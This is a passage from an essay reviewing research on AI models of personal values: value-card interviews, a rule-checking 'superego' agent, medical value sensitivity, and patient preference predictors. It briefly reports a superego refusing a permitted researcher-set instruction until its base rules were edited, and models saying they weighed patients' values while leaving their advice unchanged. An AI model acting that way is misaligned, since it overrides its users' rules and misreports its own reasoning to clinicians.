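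Someone building a twin of the nurse for triage decisions would probably learn more by asking her about twenty triage cases than by interviewing her for two hours about her childhood, neighbourhood and finances. Based on the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, they might also do better to fit a small model to her answers than to paste them into a prompt, though a newer language model could change that.

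## Values stated in conversation and turned into instructions

The most direct way to find out what matters to the nurse is to ask her. But people often answer such questions with a slogan or a single word, such as "fairness", and a computer can't predict from that which patient she would see first. Some researchers therefore try to turn what people say about their values into instructions specific enough for an AI system to follow.

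### The interview and the value card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to interview 500 people, a sample representative of the US by age, sex and politics. The interview is the first stage of a process they call Moral Graph Elicitation. A later stage pools the results by asking participants which of two values is wiser in a given context. In the interview, each participant picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider when replying. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose son won't do his homework.

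Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy shows what she cares about. In the interview, people describe what they pay attention to in such choices, because one word can cover several values. For example, one person who values honesty may watch for ways her words could mislead, while another may notice whether what she is saying feels true to herself.

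The chatbot usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when acting on the value. If the answer is a rule or a slogan, the chatbot can ask what good thing it protects. If the participant is stuck, it can ask for a story about their own life or somebody they admire. It then checks that the participant values the things they named for their own sake, and a separate prompt turns the answers into a *value card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

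In the one full transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a participant began by writing that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She recalled thinking she was pregnant at college, and said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She had since changed her mind and now looked to the Bible for guidance. In paraphrase, her card read:

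- *Title:* Religious Adherence
- *Summary:* ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs.
- *Attend to:* situations in which those beliefs guide the user's decisions; feelings of loyalty and blessing that come from following them; actions that fit them; and the consequences of not following them.

She approved the card on the condition that it applied only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with other users, which is hard to reconcile with the project's aim of combining cards to guide a model for everyone. It asked again whether she was satisfied, and she said no. When it asked a third time, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot then thanked her and ended the interview without showing her a revised card.

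The card leaves out her condition and her original judgement that abortion is murder. The second omission is deliberate, because Klingefjord and colleagues want to record the values that lead people to adopt political slogans rather than the slogans themselves. That is sensible when looking for common ground. But the card is a badly incomplete representation of her outlook, because someone whose faith permits abortion could approve it too.

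Of the participants, 97% reached a card and 89.1% felt well represented. The survey asked whether the values they had "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about, so their answers also covered cards written by other people. If a new card closely matched an existing one, the system offered the participant the existing card, and 95% said this merged card represented them well. The process ended with 85 cards, so each represented nearly six people on average.

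These figures come closer to measuring reflective endorsement than those from most of the studies so far, which never asked participants whether the model fitted them. But the median participant spent only 15 minutes on the process, and people may approve a card because it is too general to disagree with. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants a mixture of cards on themes close to their own and asked which were wise to apply to the request they had picked. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for that request and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations, but the cards may contain little that is specific to any situation. A stricter test would be to ask people a month later to pick out their own card from several similar ones, or to check whether a card helps to predict its owner's judgements.

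### Profiles built from cases and from rules

A value card is still prose, so software that shops or makes bookings for somebody has to work out whether a value applies to a particular action. One way to make a stated profile usable is to build it from cases. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) propose a formal model that does this for choices the law leaves open. They start from a questionnaire with 13 everyday scenarios. In one, you are leaving a post office when the queue machine breaks down, and you could stop to help a clerk who has started writing numbered cards by hand. In another, you find ripe fruit in a private park with an open gate and nobody around. People say what they would do and then rate four possible reasons from 1 to 5: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, social norms, and their own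 experience.

The model represents each setting as a set of true-or-false facts, such as "private property" and "no one observing", and gives each available action a score for each of the four reasons. In one example, taking the fruit scores 1, 4, 1 and 3, and leaving it scores 5, 2, 5 and 4. If the park is public, the social-norms score for taking fruit rises from 1 to 3. The person's *disposition* links a setting and its available actions to the action they choose. Software can then apply that choice to similar settings not in the questionnaire.

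For simplicity, the model gives an action the same scores for everybody, though Donati and colleagues allow for individual scores. Shared scores can misrepresent people's reasons. In their post-office example, a woman who helps the clerk rates social norms at 2 and her own experience at 5, but the designer's scores for helping are 4 for social norms and 1 for experience. A profile based on the designer's scores would describe her as someone who helps because it is expected, and might wrongly predict that she follows other norms too.

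In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025), users instead choose ready-made rule sets, for example for vegans or for people who keep Jewish dietary law, and set how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). A program called the "superego" then checks each action that another AI system proposes before that system carries it out. It first applies basic ethical rules that are the same for everyone and override the user's choices. If the action passes, the program checks it against the user's own rules. It blocks anything that breaks a level-5 rule, asks the user when the rules conflict or are unclear, and otherwise suggests an alternative.

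Suppose a man is vegan but always eats the cake his grandmother bakes for him. The superego's vegan rules allow exceptions, such as second-hand leather, but he would have to think of the cake in advance. Donati and colleagues' model could learn about this exception from his answer to a scenario about visiting family, but only if the designer had included a fact such as "a relative made the food". The strictness setting is also ambiguous, because a level-3 vegan might be strict about meat and relaxed about honey, or fairly relaxed about everything.

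There is little evidence yet that either approach represents people well. Watson and colleagues report that the superego reduced harm scores by up to 98.3% on standard safety tests, and that Claude Sonnet 4 refused every harmful instruction in one of those tests when using it. But these tests consist of requests that nearly everybody would want a system to refuse, so they do little to test the personal rules. Watson and colleagues left the question of whether users feel the system follows their preferences to future studies.

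One of Watson and colleagues' informal tests suggests that a stated rule may not determine what the system does. They added an instruction to a rule set that the superego should answer requests on a certain topic by having the other system write a poem about trees. The superego complied at first, but began to refuse after users repeatedly triggered the instruction within a short time. It complied again once the researchers edited the basic ethical rules to permit such instructions. They see "almost intuitive suspicion" in this, and the refusal was arguably welcome, since the instruction resembled an attack. But a program that interprets rules this freely might also refuse to follow an unusual religious rule that its user sincerely holds.

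### Do models act on the values they are given?

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested more systematically whether stated values change what language models recommend in medicine. The test used two cases, a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case either came with no stated preferences or included a sentence from the patient that expressed one side of one of six value dimensions:

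- hearing all the options or being told what to do
- quality or length of life
- taking risks or playing safe
- accepting a complex treatment plan or needing a simple one
- ignoring cost or keeping it down
- natural or conventional treatment

Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5. Basu measured sensitivity as the change in this rating caused by the patient's statement, divided by 4, the largest possible change. A move from 2 to 3 therefore scores 0.25.

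| Model | Rating with no stated values | Average sensitivity | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 statements |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

The last column leaves out the first and fourth dimensions, because Basu didn't expect them to make treatment more or less aggressive.

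The models marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every case. This is unsurprising, since they were prompted to take stated values into account and to record in a field whether they had. Basu concludes that models can mention a patient's values without adjusting their advice in proportion, so these acknowledgments should not reassure anyone.

The low sensitivity scores look worse than they are, however, because the highest possible average on the eight statements in the last column is 0.5. Four of the statements should raise the rating and four should lower it. A model that starts at 2 can go up by three points but down by only one, so it can move at most two points on average, which gives a score of 0.5. The limit is the same for any other starting point *b*, because 5 − *b* and *b* − 1 always add up to 4. The models averaged about 0.17 to 0.30, so they moved between a third and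 three fifths as far as they could. (Basu's text describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't match the study's own index.) Few patients would want the most aggressive treatment available on the basis of one sentence, so a model shouldn't always move as far as it can.

The direction of the changes is more worrying. In at least six of the table's seven misses, the rating did not move. For example, Gemini's rating rose by two points for patients who wanted to live as long as possible, but did not change for those who cared more about quality of life. Since it started at 2, its usual advice may already have suited them, but only by luck. GPT-5.2 started at 4 in the heart case, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment would need the model to respond to what she said.

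Basu tried six remedies on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case, in which the model's ratings had moved in the expected direction for four of the eight statements. Making the model score each treatment against the patient's values raised this to five, as did making it state its own default leanings first. Giving it worked examples made the ratings move further but no more often in the expected direction, and so did asking what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite values. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its sensitivity. A second pass, in which the model reviewed the advice as an ethics auditor, could not have made a difference because the review was not fed back into the recommendation. None of the changes was statistically significant.

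This was a small pilot, with two cases and one run of each combination. The ratings came from the models themselves, so a model could have changed its advice without changing its rating. Clinicians would have to read the recommendations to tell whether the advice had changed.

Even in a better study, nobody would know how far the ratings should move. "Quality of life matters more than length of life" doesn't specify whether the patient would give up a month or five years to avoid severe side effects. Her choices between treatments with different survival times could show the size of that tradeoff, as the kidney choices did for years of life and dependents. Her statement is still useful because it gives a reason that the choices alone might not reveal.

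### When people don't act on what they say

People's stated values can also conflict with their conduct, which may be why Park and colleagues' interview-based twins predicted choices in real-money games so poorly. A modeller then has to decide which to follow.

Donati and colleagues compare their approach to a behaviourist view from decision theory, on which a person prefers one option to another if and only if they choose it whenever they can. But their questionnaire records what people say they would do, which isn't quite the same as what they do. Klingefjord and colleagues reject inferring values from behaviour because it treats people as black boxes and produces models that nobody can inspect. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof counts against relying on behaviour alone, but it also applies to what people say.

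The idea of a disposition explains some of the conflicts. A glass that survives a fall because it was packed in foam is still fragile, and a kind person who is curt with a colleague on an exhausting day may still be kind. Donati and colleagues assume that people act consistently in similar situations, though they accept that this assumption can fail. When a helpful person acts selfishly, they presume that something interfered. That is reasonable for an occasional lapse, but a modeller who explained every selfish act this way could never discover that someone who calls himself helpful isn't.

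If the vegan buys cheese most Fridays, his shopping record shows the purchases but not the reason for them. He may regret them, in which case an assistant that learned from the record would make it harder for him to live by his values. He may think that cheese from his neighbour's goats harms no animal, so that his statement was too broad. He may have stopped being vegan and forgotten to update his profile. Or he may like to be thought of as vegan without caring much about veganism.

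I think a representation of his moral outlook should follow his considered statement, because his outlook is what he judges to be right, not what he buys. His conduct is still good evidence of whether the statement is sincere, precise and up to date. The system could show him the record and ask whether he stands by it or by the statement. If he regrets buying the cheese, the system could keep the rule for an assistant to follow when it shops for him. It could separately note that he tends to break the rule, which a shop would need to know to predict next Friday's sales.

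Asking him may also change his answer. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, particularly with technologies that adapt to them. A question about the cheese might make him stricter, or prompt him to invent an excuse that he then comes to believe. The wording and persistence of the questions matter too, as when the chatbot tried three times to get the Christian participant's approval. A careful system would accept "no" as an answer, store his own words alongside its summary, and ask again later in neutral terms.

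## Predicting what patients would want when they cannot say

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who had a cardiac arrest at home and suffered a severe brain injury. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted doctors to continue treatment.

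In many countries a surrogate, usually a relative, is supposed to follow the standard of *substituted judgement* and choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that doctors should do what she would have decided. A computer model can at best help answer the question. The main alternative standard is *best interests*, under which the surrogate picks whatever would do most for the patient's overall well-being, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains.

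People can record their wishes in an advance directive, but most never do, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

### From demographic averages to personal data

Relatives are not very good at substituted judgement. A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found them wrong in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues estimate that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. A predictor that is right 70% of the time would be 20 percentage points better than a coin toss, but only a few points better than a relative who is right two times in three.

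Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to do better. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about hypothetical illnesses, record facts such as each respondent's age, gender and insurance status, and use the correlations between these facts and the answers to predict what a particular patient would want. The correlations might show, for example, that most young women with S's background would not want tube feeding in her condition. The predictor is a population model with some demographic adjustments.

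Critics objected that such a model uses the wrong kind of evidence. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares using it to sentencing an offender based partly on how often people of the same race reoffend. Even accurate statistics about a group are not facts about what motivates the individual.

Earp and colleagues designed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4) to meet this objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material from or about the patient. They list several possible sources:

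- emails, posts and health records
- the patient's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments
- choices between options that trade one good against another, perhaps presented as a game
- relatives' answers to questions about the patient

Developers could also start from a model already trained on population data. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want feeding to continue.

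### What the prototypes predicted

Eighteen years after the idea of a patient preference predictor first appeared, no clinic had adopted one, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited*. Researchers have tested several prototypes, though none is quite the system Earp and colleagues describe.

Starke and Jox, two critics of the P4, helped build the preference predictor tested on the most people. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on information that health records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' choices more accurately than their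 partners did, with accuracy reaching 70.6%. Since even the demographic model did better than the partners, the result supports Rid and Wendler's original idea at least as much as the personalised version.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 choices between two treatments and asked it to predict the answers to 20 more. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time with a fixed set of examples and 69.9% with a random set. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

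This seems to conflict with the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, in which 20 examples in a prompt made almost no difference. But the 50 patients here were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng and colleagues, describes accuracy of about 70% as a result for average choices in data with homogeneous preferences. If all the patients weigh survival against cost in much the same way, GPT-4 can learn what they all want from one patient's examples. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can learn a pattern of trade-offs from examples, but not that it can learn how one patient's preferences differ from another's.

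A third prototype, ACPAgent, did make predictions for real individuals. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 15 people in Singapore aged 41 to 68. The participants selected activities and goals that mattered to them, such as independence and avoiding suffering, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost. Then, in each of five scenarios, they said whether they would want CPR, saw a recommendation that GPT-4o had generated from their selections, ratings and earlier feedback, and said whether they agreed with it.

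Participants agreed with 65 of ACPAgent's 75 recommendations (86.7%), but nine of those 65 were the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. ACPAgent matched participants' first choices in only 56 cases (74.7%). The table breaks these results down by scenario, using the individual decisions that Sim and colleagues published. The last column shows how many first choices one would match by giving everyone the group's most common answer.

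| Scenario | Wanted CPR | Matched by ACPAgent | Matched by most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable infection | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years to live | 8 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Nursing home, worries about cost and care | 6 of 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, relatives in conflict | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 32 of 75 | 56 | 53 |

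ACPAgent therefore matched only three more choices than a method that predicts the most common answer for everyone. The comparison slightly favors that method, because the most common answer is known only after everyone has replied. ACPAgent did better in the two scenarios that split the group, where it matched 24 of 30 choices against 17, but worse in the other three, where it matched 32 of 45 against 36. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern with everyday dilemmas, although the 15 people in the ACPAgent test are too few to confirm it.

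The nine reversals are hard to interpret. ACPAgent's explanation may have reminded some participants of a goal they had overlooked, and Sim and colleagues suggest that it could act as a "reflective mirror". But some participants may have just deferred to it. One accepted a recommendation opposite to their own choice in three scenarios in a row. Asking participants again a few weeks later, without a recommendation on the screen, would show whether their new answers had lasted. For a patient like S, the relevant figure is 74.7%, because she cannot reconsider her choice in response to a recommendation. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, NUS Medicine's web page for a project to develop such a system, cites only the 86.7% figure.

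Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one of their settings. The activities they valued stayed fairly stable, while their goals for care and trade-offs changed more. One woman cut her ratings for pain and cost from 5 to 1 after the nursing-home scenario. Some people changed settings to steer the system rather than because their views had shifted, so it is unclear how many changed their minds.

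### Checking a prediction about someone who cannot answer

These tests measure how well a model predicts what people say they would want in an imagined situation. That is useful because advance directives also record preferences about imagined situations. But a healthy volunteer may choose differently when she is ill. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, even though a patient who wanted CPR and didn't get it will usually die, while one who gets unwanted CPR may be able to refuse further treatment.

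Checking predictions for real incapacitated patients is harder still. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that these patients can't confirm a prediction, that many will never be able to, and that those who recover may no longer think as they did before. They propose testing predictors on competent people, and where possible on people who are close to losing capacity. (One of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.)

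The researcher Ahmad faces this problem in a project based on patient data from Harborview. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it, and the long-term aim is to be right about two thirds of the time. That would be no better than the review's estimate for relatives. Survivors are also unrepresentative, because patients who would have refused treatment, and whose doctors respected that, are less likely to survive.

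Earp and colleagues find Park and colleagues' digital twins encouraging, and write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% was relative to the participants' own consistency, so one can't compare it with the share of choices that relatives get right. Marchegiani (2026), who is on the other side of the debate, makes a similar mistake in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* when she describes the twins as correct 84% of the time.

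### Is a P4 unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani's main argument is a dilemma. Either a patient's digital records contain evidence of what she would want, or they don't.

In one hypothetical case, Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, she messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. Her family can read the message and see how recent it was, whom she was writing to and whether she was joking. A P4 fine-tuned on the message would add nothing and would hide this context.

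If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 will still produce an answer, but it can only base that answer on patterns among people in general. It then does what the old demographic predictor did, except that its answer looks personal and may even imitate her style. Since nobody can trace the answer back to particular messages, her family can't tell whether it is based on her own writing or on those general patterns.

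Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's records and show her own words, with dates and sources, sorted into statements for and against the treatment.

The dilemma is convincing for emails and social media posts, but it doesn't account for evidence that is informative only in bulk. No single kidney choice in the earlier studies shows how many years of life one dependent is worth to the person choosing, but a few hundred choices together do. If S had answered 40 questions that traded length of life against awareness, pain and dependence, a retriever could only give her husband the 40 answers, and he would have to work out her priorities himself. A small fitted model could work them out for him and show him the weights, so Marchegiani's complaint about opacity wouldn't apply.

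The retriever's output also involves more interpretation than it seems to. In Marchegiani's example, it lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the reasons to think she would refuse life-sustaining treatment, and her remark "My faith is a big part of who I am" among the reasons to think she would want it. Neither inference is safe, because plenty of donors want every chance to live and plenty of religious people would refuse a ventilator. Sorting the statements this way relies on assumptions about donors and believers in general, which is the kind of reasoning Marchegiani wanted to avoid. Showing the quotations unsorted would be more faithful to Alice.

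Earp and colleagues partly answer the objection that a P4 is opaque by suggesting that it could give reasons for its predictions. It could, for example, cite an email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. People could then judge how much weight the email deserves. This helps only if the email exists and the prediction depends on it, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer.

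A sensible design would combine the two proposals by retrieving what the patient wrote, making a prediction, and showing both. If the system found nothing relevant, it would label the prediction as an estimate based on other people. Privacy would remain a problem, and Marchegiani accepts that her retriever makes it worse, because a search for medical wishes could also show the family evidence of an affair.

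### Can it work, and should anyone want it to?

Sharadin doubts that language models are the right tool. Earp and colleagues had reasoned that these models are built for prediction, so with good enough data they should be able to predict medical preferences too. Sharadin replies that climate models are also built for prediction, and nobody expects them to predict medical preferences. The comparison is a little unfair, because people express their preferences in language, which is what language models learn from. But proponents still have to show that skill at continuing text carries over to predicting choices about treatment, and the evidence so far suggests that it carries over modestly.

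Sharadin also worries that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answer. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can combine and test many prompts, and that framing affects people's answers too. They adopt another commentator's motto, "let's build them and find out". They seem right on this point. A hospital could phrase the question about S in 20 different ways and treat any disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. If a polite prompt produced "continue feeding" and a blunt one produced "stop", the hospital would have no usable prediction.

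Disagreement between models is harder to deal with. Earp and colleagues list five versions of the P4, each of which developers could build in many ways. Two models that are each right 70% of the time could disagree in up to 60% of yes-or-no cases. More testing might show which is better on average, but not which is right about S. Her husband and parents also disagree, so the problem isn't unique to computers. But a doctor can hear both sides of the family, whereas a hospital with only one model would never learn that another model gives a different answer.

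Sharadin's moral objection is that a system rewarded only for accurate prediction can raise its score by making people easier to predict. He has in mind recommendation systems, which may change what users like as well as identify it. Nothing can influence S now, but this is a greater risk for people who train a P4 while they are well. Nobody rewarded GPT-4o for persuading the users of ACPAgent, yet agreement rose from 56 cases to 65 after they had read its explanations. A developer who kept whichever version scored the highest agreement might unintentionally keep the most persuasive one. Scoring the model only against choices that people make before they see a recommendation would largely remove that incentive.

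Sharadin would prefer to get more people to write advance directives, for instance by requiring one for publicly subsidised non-emergency care. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of encouragement have had little success. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions. Sharadin could reply that requiring people to write directives is different from encouraging them to. But people who must fill in a form before seeing a doctor may not give it much thought, and a hasty directive would bind them more firmly than a prediction would.

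### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Suppose a demographic model predicts that S would refuse tube feeding because most women her age would. The prediction is correct, but her reason would have been that she could not bear to live without recognising her family. On a strict version of the view that Sharadin and the philosopher Stephen John defend, those who decide for her should rely only on considerations that she would have taken into account. On that view, relying on the prediction would fail to respect her, even though it is correct.

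Earp and colleagues reply that knowing a preference can be useful even without knowing the reason for it. If Grandpa wants no treatment when he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can act on that without knowing why, as long as his situation is clearly one he had in mind. The reason matters when the situation changes. If S recovered enough to recognise her mother, her reason for refusing would disappear, but a model based on age and gender might still predict refusal. Process fidelity therefore helps guard against wrong predictions, as well as being a form of respect.

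Whether a correct prediction respects S's autonomy also depends on what autonomy is. Benzinger and colleagues' survey of German physicians, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which means weighing the options and deciding for oneself, from autonomy as authenticity, which means that decisions fit the person's preferences. A P4 might help with authenticity, though less for patients who are unusual for their age or background, but neither a P4 nor a relative can help with sovereignty.

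Annoni, another critic, holds that a preference has the authority of an autonomous choice only if the patient expressed it through a specific act of self-determination, such as writing a directive. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* makes a related point: a prediction reconstructs what a patient would probably want but does not express her will. That description seems correct, but it counts against her husband's guess as much as a computer's, unless she had appointed him to decide for her. Appointing him would have been an act of self-determination, and so would authorising a P4. If Annoni is right, the patient's permission matters more than whether the prediction used her emails or data from other people.

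In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) argued against the demographic predictor on the grounds that patients can also have views about how others decide for them. A woman may want her sister to choose even if a computer would choose more accurately. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could predict this preference as well, but then doctors would be consulting a P4 to find out whether the patient would object to a P4. Doctors would do better to ask people while they are well, since this is one question and much easier to answer than a form covering every possible illness.

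A correct prediction therefore gives S the treatment she would have chosen, which is valuable even though she didn't make the decision. A lucky coin toss would give her the same treatment, but without any attempt to find out what she wanted. Looking for evidence about her is such an attempt, and statistics about similar patients are evidence too, though weaker than her own words. Ignoring an accurate predictor because its evidence is impersonal could leave her with a treatment she would have hated.

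Earp and colleagues agree with another commentator, Schwan, that a P4 should aim at the patient's deeper values instead of the choice she would actually make. If she would refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors should not withhold the drug for that reason. This is humane, but a P4 that disregarded the fear would score lower on the tests described above, which measure whether a model's predictions match what people choose. Somebody also has to decide which fears to disregard. When a healthy person's choices might reflect either a value or a mistake, a researcher can ask which it is, but it is too late to ask S.

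### Leaving the thought of death to a computer

Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, argues that autonomy is valuable both because it helps people get what they prefer and because it lets them live with integrity, by working out which of their preferences matter most. Daus follows Kierkegaard and Heidegger in thinking that facing death helps with this, because people can better judge which projects and relationships are worth having if they keep in mind that death is certain, may come at any time and will end them all.

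Writing an advance directive encourages this kind of reflection. So does acting as a surrogate, because the surrogate has to think about the patient's death from the patient's point of view. Daus fears that if a P4 replaced both, patients and relatives would lose these occasions to reflect. In the slides for his talk, he imagines patients who merely tick a box on a consent form.

Earp and colleagues would keep the P4 optional and leave doctors and relatives responsible for the decision. They also welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct. This would address Daus's worry about lost reflection only if people read the draft. Most people now write no directive, so a P4 may not replace much reflection. But users of ACPAgent had to imagine five serious illnesses in one session, and a P4 built from a person's old emails would not require them to do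 anything similar.

The argument about surrogates is weaker. Substituted judgement exists for the patient's sake, so a relative's chance to learn from the experience can't justify a less accurate decision. Many relatives also find the responsibility deeply distressing. Other critics fear that families will feel pressured to accept whatever the P4 predicts. Earp and colleagues accept that this could happen and want small trials to measure the pressure before the P4 is used more widely.

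### When the person has changed

In another version of Alice's story, she belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often wrote that she agreed. Recently she had told a close friend that she had doubts, but she still gave her family the old view because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the opinion that appears most often in its training data. That would be a bad error, because when a competent person changes her mind, the later view should count.

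Alice had doubts, but she had not clearly changed her mind. Developers could give recent messages more weight in training, but that would not settle which of the two views she was currently expressing was sincere. A retriever would not settle it either, and it would also show her family what she had been hiding from them. The prediction for Alice should probably be close to 50%.

S's case raises no such conflict. If she has no awareness, she has no present feelings that could conflict with her past values, and those values are the best available guide. The case for substituted judgement is strongest for patients like her.

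It is weaker for patients who are awake. Suppose the nurse from the earlier sections wrote at 55 that if she ever had severe dementia, she would not want antibiotics for pneumonia. At 80 she has severe dementia and does not remember writing this. She enjoys music and her grandson's visits. Then she catches pneumonia. An accurate P4 would predict with near certainty that she would refuse the antibiotics.

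That prediction is right if we imagine the nurse deciding at 55, but it may be wrong if we imagine her deciding at 80, able to reason again and still fond of her present life. We can't settle which of the two to imagine by gathering more data about her past.

There is a good case for siding with the younger nurse. She understood the illness, thought about it carefully and cared how her whole life would go, including its end. People also make wills and promises because they want to settle some things in advance. But the older woman is the one who would die, for the sake of values she no longer holds. Healthy people may also be poor judges of how they will feel about an illness they have never had. Earp and colleagues allow that some experiences may change a patient so much that she is, in a sense, no longer the same person. They recommend asking incapacitated patients about their current attitudes,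 both as clues to their earlier wishes and because those attitudes may deserve consideration themselves.

In the nurse's case, the second reason should probably decide. A short course of antibiotics would be a small burden and would let her keep a life she visibly enjoys. Her earlier refusal would weigh more if the treatment were painful or frightening, because then her past values and her present experience would both count against it. A P4 that captures only what she once wanted would leave out much of what her doctors need to consider.

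A patient's recovery also doesn't settle whether her earlier or later values should have counted. Suppose a P4 predicts that Alice would refuse life support after a crash, her doctors treat her anyway, and after two years of paralysis she is glad to be alive. The prediction may still have correctly reflected her values before the crash. A study like Ahmad's, which relies on survivors to confirm the model's choices, would probably record it as an error.

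## A personal moral adviser and what it could teach its user

Unlike a patient such as S, a healthy user can dispute a computer's prediction about her, and might learn something by doing so. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes an artificial moral adviser, an AI system meant to help its user reach better moral decisions. The system, called iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"), would learn a person's values from her own writings and records.

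### From records to advice

The user would choose the training material herself. It could include her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas, speech recordings and records of her online behaviour. Developers would fine-tune a language model on this material and could later connect the model to her email, calendar, financial data and fitness tracker. The model could run on her own computer to protect her privacy.

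Letting the user choose what to include is good for privacy but bad for accuracy. A man who leaves out the emails in which he bullied a junior colleague, because he considers them out of character, will get a portrait that doesn't show the bullying.

Earlier designs for moral advisers apply a ready-made moral theory, follow values that the user states, or question her as Socrates might. Giubilini co-wrote a 2018 proposal that relied on stated values, but he and his colleagues now object that people often don't know their own values, and that values change with experience. iSAGE would infer the user's values from what she has written and done. If she asked about a job offer, it might reply that someone who has made her choices tends to put family and fairness before career, and would therefore probably turn the job down. It would also give a confidence level and list the facts it had relied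 on. Giubilini and colleagues think even a reply she rejects could be useful, because she would have to consider whether the description fits her.

The expected benefits are self-knowledge and self-creation. People remember their past selectively, often in their own favour, and miss habits that their friends sometimes notice. A model with dated records could correct some of these errors and show where a user's conduct departs from the values she professes. Self-creation means deciding what kind of person to become. Giubilini and colleagues favour the view that a person's self is fairly stable in the short term, but that choices and circumstances reshape it over the years. iSAGE could show a user how she has been changing, so that she could encourage or resist the change.

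Their example is Alex, who cares about family and loyalty. She calls her parents every week and visits every holiday, until a new job brings long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE would detect the longer gaps between visits from her calendar and email, and suggest video calls before her trips. It could also tell her that family had become less important to her over the past year, compared with career and success.

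That last inference is much less secure than the others. Suppose Alex had 40 free weekends last year and spent 10 with her parents, and this year she had 12 and spent four with them. Her visits fell by 60%, but the share of her free weekends she spent with them rose from 25% to 33%. Her calendar is equally consistent with her valuing her family as much as ever and having less time. Taking the job was also a choice and may reveal something about her priorities, but she may have taken it to pay for her father's care, which the calendar wouldn't show.

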